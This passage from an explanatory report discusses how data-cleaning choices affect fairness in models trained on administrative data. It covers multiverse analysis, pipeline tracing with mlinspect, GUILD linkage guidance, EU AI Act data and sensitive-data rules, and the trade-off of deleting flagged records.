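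A team can avoid much of this trouble by choosing at random which records to keep. If staff don't have time to repair 400 messy records, they can repair a random 100 and give each a weight of 4. They then know each record's chance of being kept, and the repaired records differ from the others only by luck. Weighting the 100 records increases their influence on a model trained on the file, but the model still learns nothing about situations that appeared only in the other 300.

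### Repeating an analysis under many cleaning choices

An analyst who doesn't know which cleaning rule is best can try several. For example, combining three ways of treating blanks with four outlier rules and two linkage thresholds produces 24 versions of a dataset. If a model does worse for a minority group in all 24, the finding doesn't depend on which of those rules the analyst chose. If it does worse only in the versions without incomplete records, the analyst can investigate whether removing those records caused the problem. Psychologists developed this approach, called multiverse analysis, to find out how much a result depends on researchers' choices.

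Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted multiverse analysis to fairness. Using American census survey data, they trained models to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, which gave 61,440 combinations. Their fairness measure is the largest difference between racial groups in true positive or false positive rates, so 0 means equal rates and 1 is the worst possible score. The scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were only weakly related to the models' overall performance.

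One of the nine decisions, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, was not among the ten most influential decisions or combinations of decisions. How the researchers split the data into training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness scores, and its interaction with the cut-off for a positive prediction explained another 31.3%.

This suggests that deleting small groups doesn't always have a large effect, but the measure is very sensitive to tiny groups. It compares nine racial groups, the smallest of which made up about 0.01% of the data. In a file of 100,000 people, that would be ten people, with only a few in the test set. A single prediction could then change the score greatly, which may be one reason the split mattered so much.

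The choice of evaluation affected the scores even more than the design of the models. Simson and colleagues scored each model in 28 ways, for example by merging all minorities into one group, leaving small groups out of the test data or testing only US citizens. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9. Two models that they examined closely scored 1.0 and 0.64 under the main evaluation, but both scored a perfect 0 under another. A dishonest developer could report only the best result, so Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all of them. They also warn against simply picking the fairest combination. They studied only one prediction task, and the most important decisions could differ for other tasks.

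This analysis need not take much computing. A random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most influential decisions, but not to rank the minor ones reliably. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that the statistical models analysts use for such rankings often fit the results poorly, and that analysts seldom report the fit. It also notes that AI programming tools introduce decisions that analysts accept without full scrutiny. An analyst who has to list every cleaning choice is more likely to notice those decisions.

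*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) says that outsiders usually do this kind of analysis after a study is published, and argues that the original researchers should do it themselves. For data cleaning, another reason is that outsiders often receive only the cleaned file, so they cannot try a different rule on the removed records.

### Tracking losses through a pipeline

Cleaning code may contain dozens of steps, and one that removes rare records, such as a line that drops incomplete rows, can look harmless. mlinspect, a software library described in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024), works out the sequence of operations in such code and traces how each one changes sensitive groups' share of the data. It can also track which original records each later record came from. The extra work is constant per record, so it grows in proportion to the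 size of the file.

A tool like mlinspect can find the step that caused a loss, but someone still has to decide how large a change matters. An alert set to trigger when a group's share of the file falls by one percentage point would miss a group that lost a fifth of its records but whose share fell only from 5% to 4.2%. It would also miss a loss of emergency records spread equally across groups, unless the analyst treats "emergency" as a group. There is little public evidence on how many organisations use mlinspect or whether it has made their models fairer.

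Software cannot trace losses that happen in another organisation. In record linkage, one agency often supplies the data, another links them and a university analyses the result. To protect privacy, the linkers usually see only identifying details such as names and dates of birth, and the analysts see only information such as health or income. *GUILD* (Gilbert, Lafferty and colleagues, 2017) explains how this separation can increase bias. Babies who die in their first day or two may have no name or NHS number yet, so their records are harder to link. Because the linkers don't know that these babies died and the analysts don't know that their records failed to link, the study may underestimate infant mortality.

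GUILD is guidance on what each organisation should tell the next:

| Who | What to share |
|---|---|
| Data provider | Who is in the file, how it treated people who opted out, and how it checked and cleaned identifiers |
| Data linker | Numbers linked and unlinked, a comparison of their characteristics, match scores for individual records, and weights that make the linked file resemble its source |
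| Analyst | How the analysis allowed for linkage errors, and how far the results depend on assumptions about them |

The linker should also report how many records it excluded or changed, for example because they were duplicates or had improbable dates. An analyst with this information could use the weights described above, or repeat the analysis with only the most certain links.

Gilbert and colleagues describe GUILD as a set of principles, not a minimum standard or a checklist, so an organisation can't really fail to comply with it. A small group of British experts wrote it and consulted others, but they had no formal process for reaching consensus. The reasoning is convincing, but it is hard to find figures on how many linkage projects follow GUILD or whether their results are less biased.

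### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act turns some of this advice into law for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. Developers must properly manage cleaning and other data operations, look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, take steps against those biases, and identify gaps in the data.

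These requirements can conflict. Deleting every incomplete or doubtful record leaves a file more complete and with fewer errors, but it may no longer be representative. The words "to the best extent possible" allow the developer to keep some imperfect records. Article 10 does not set a maximum deletion rate or require a log of deleted records. But the Act separately requires technical documentation that lets authorities assess compliance, and a table of deletion rates by group would be useful evidence.

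To produce that table, a developer may need to know people's race, health or religion, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules on this. It left the data-quality standard alone but moved the rules on sensitive data from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary, and only if they meet six conditions:

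- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the developer applies up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
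- The developer's records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

Article 4a also extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but it does not require them to check for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such use still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text kept that limit.

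Two of the conditions make later audits harder. Once a developer deletes its data on race, nobody can calculate deletion rates by race for a new cleaning rule. The ban on access by other parties may keep the data from an outside auditor. A developer can reduce the first problem by calculating the rates before deleting the data and keeping each group's totals, provided the groups are large enough that the totals identify no one.

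The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 4a already applies, but Article 10 does not yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Much of the AI that uses administrative data could therefore run for several more years before Article 10 covers it.

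### What keeping records costs

Someone could steal or misuse any extra copy of a raw file. EU data protection law also limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, so it cannot keep a raw file of such data forever. *A framework for centering racial equity throughout the administrative data life cycle* (Hawn Nelson and Zanti, 2020) advises agencies to collect only what they need and to set clear rules for destroying data after use. But the framework, written with a working group of American officials, researchers and community organisers, also criticises agencies that fail to document inaccurate or incomplete data. A reasonable compromise is to keep the raw file under restricted access until a fixed date, and to keep a log without names for longer.

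Measuring losses by group can also require collecting new sensitive information. When Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began recording the sexual orientation and gender identity of young people in its child welfare system, it had to address privacy concerns, decide what to share with outsiders and pay for changes to its computer systems. Hawn Nelson and Zanti present this as good practice because it let the county see how these young people fared. But a young person might reasonably not want the county to have this information.

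Privacy measures can also remove rare records. In GUILD, Gilbert and colleagues note that data linkers sometimes suppress outlying values or merge detailed categories before releasing a file, because unusual people are the easiest to identify. They disagreed most about whether this is acceptable. Analysts should at least know when it has been done, because they can't tell from the file that these people are missing.

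Keeping doubtful records also keeps some errors. An agency should correct a known error, such as a living pensioner recorded as dead, immediately. The difficult cases are flagged records that nobody has checked. If q is the share of flags that are right, deleting all the flagged records does less harm than keeping them only if

**q × harm from keeping a wrong record > (1 − q) × harm from losing a correct one**

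With the detector that was right 35% of the time, deleting a flagged record is better only if keeping an error is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as losing a correct record. With one that is right 85% of the time, deletion is better unless losing a correct record is more than 5.7 times as harmful as keeping an error. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, and they often fall on different people. When both are large, it is worth paying someone to check the record. For example, a hospital file might show a patient on ten times the usual dose of a drug. If the dose is a typing error, a model trained on the file could learn to recommend a dangerous amount. If it is correct, the record may be the only one in the file of a patient who needs that much.
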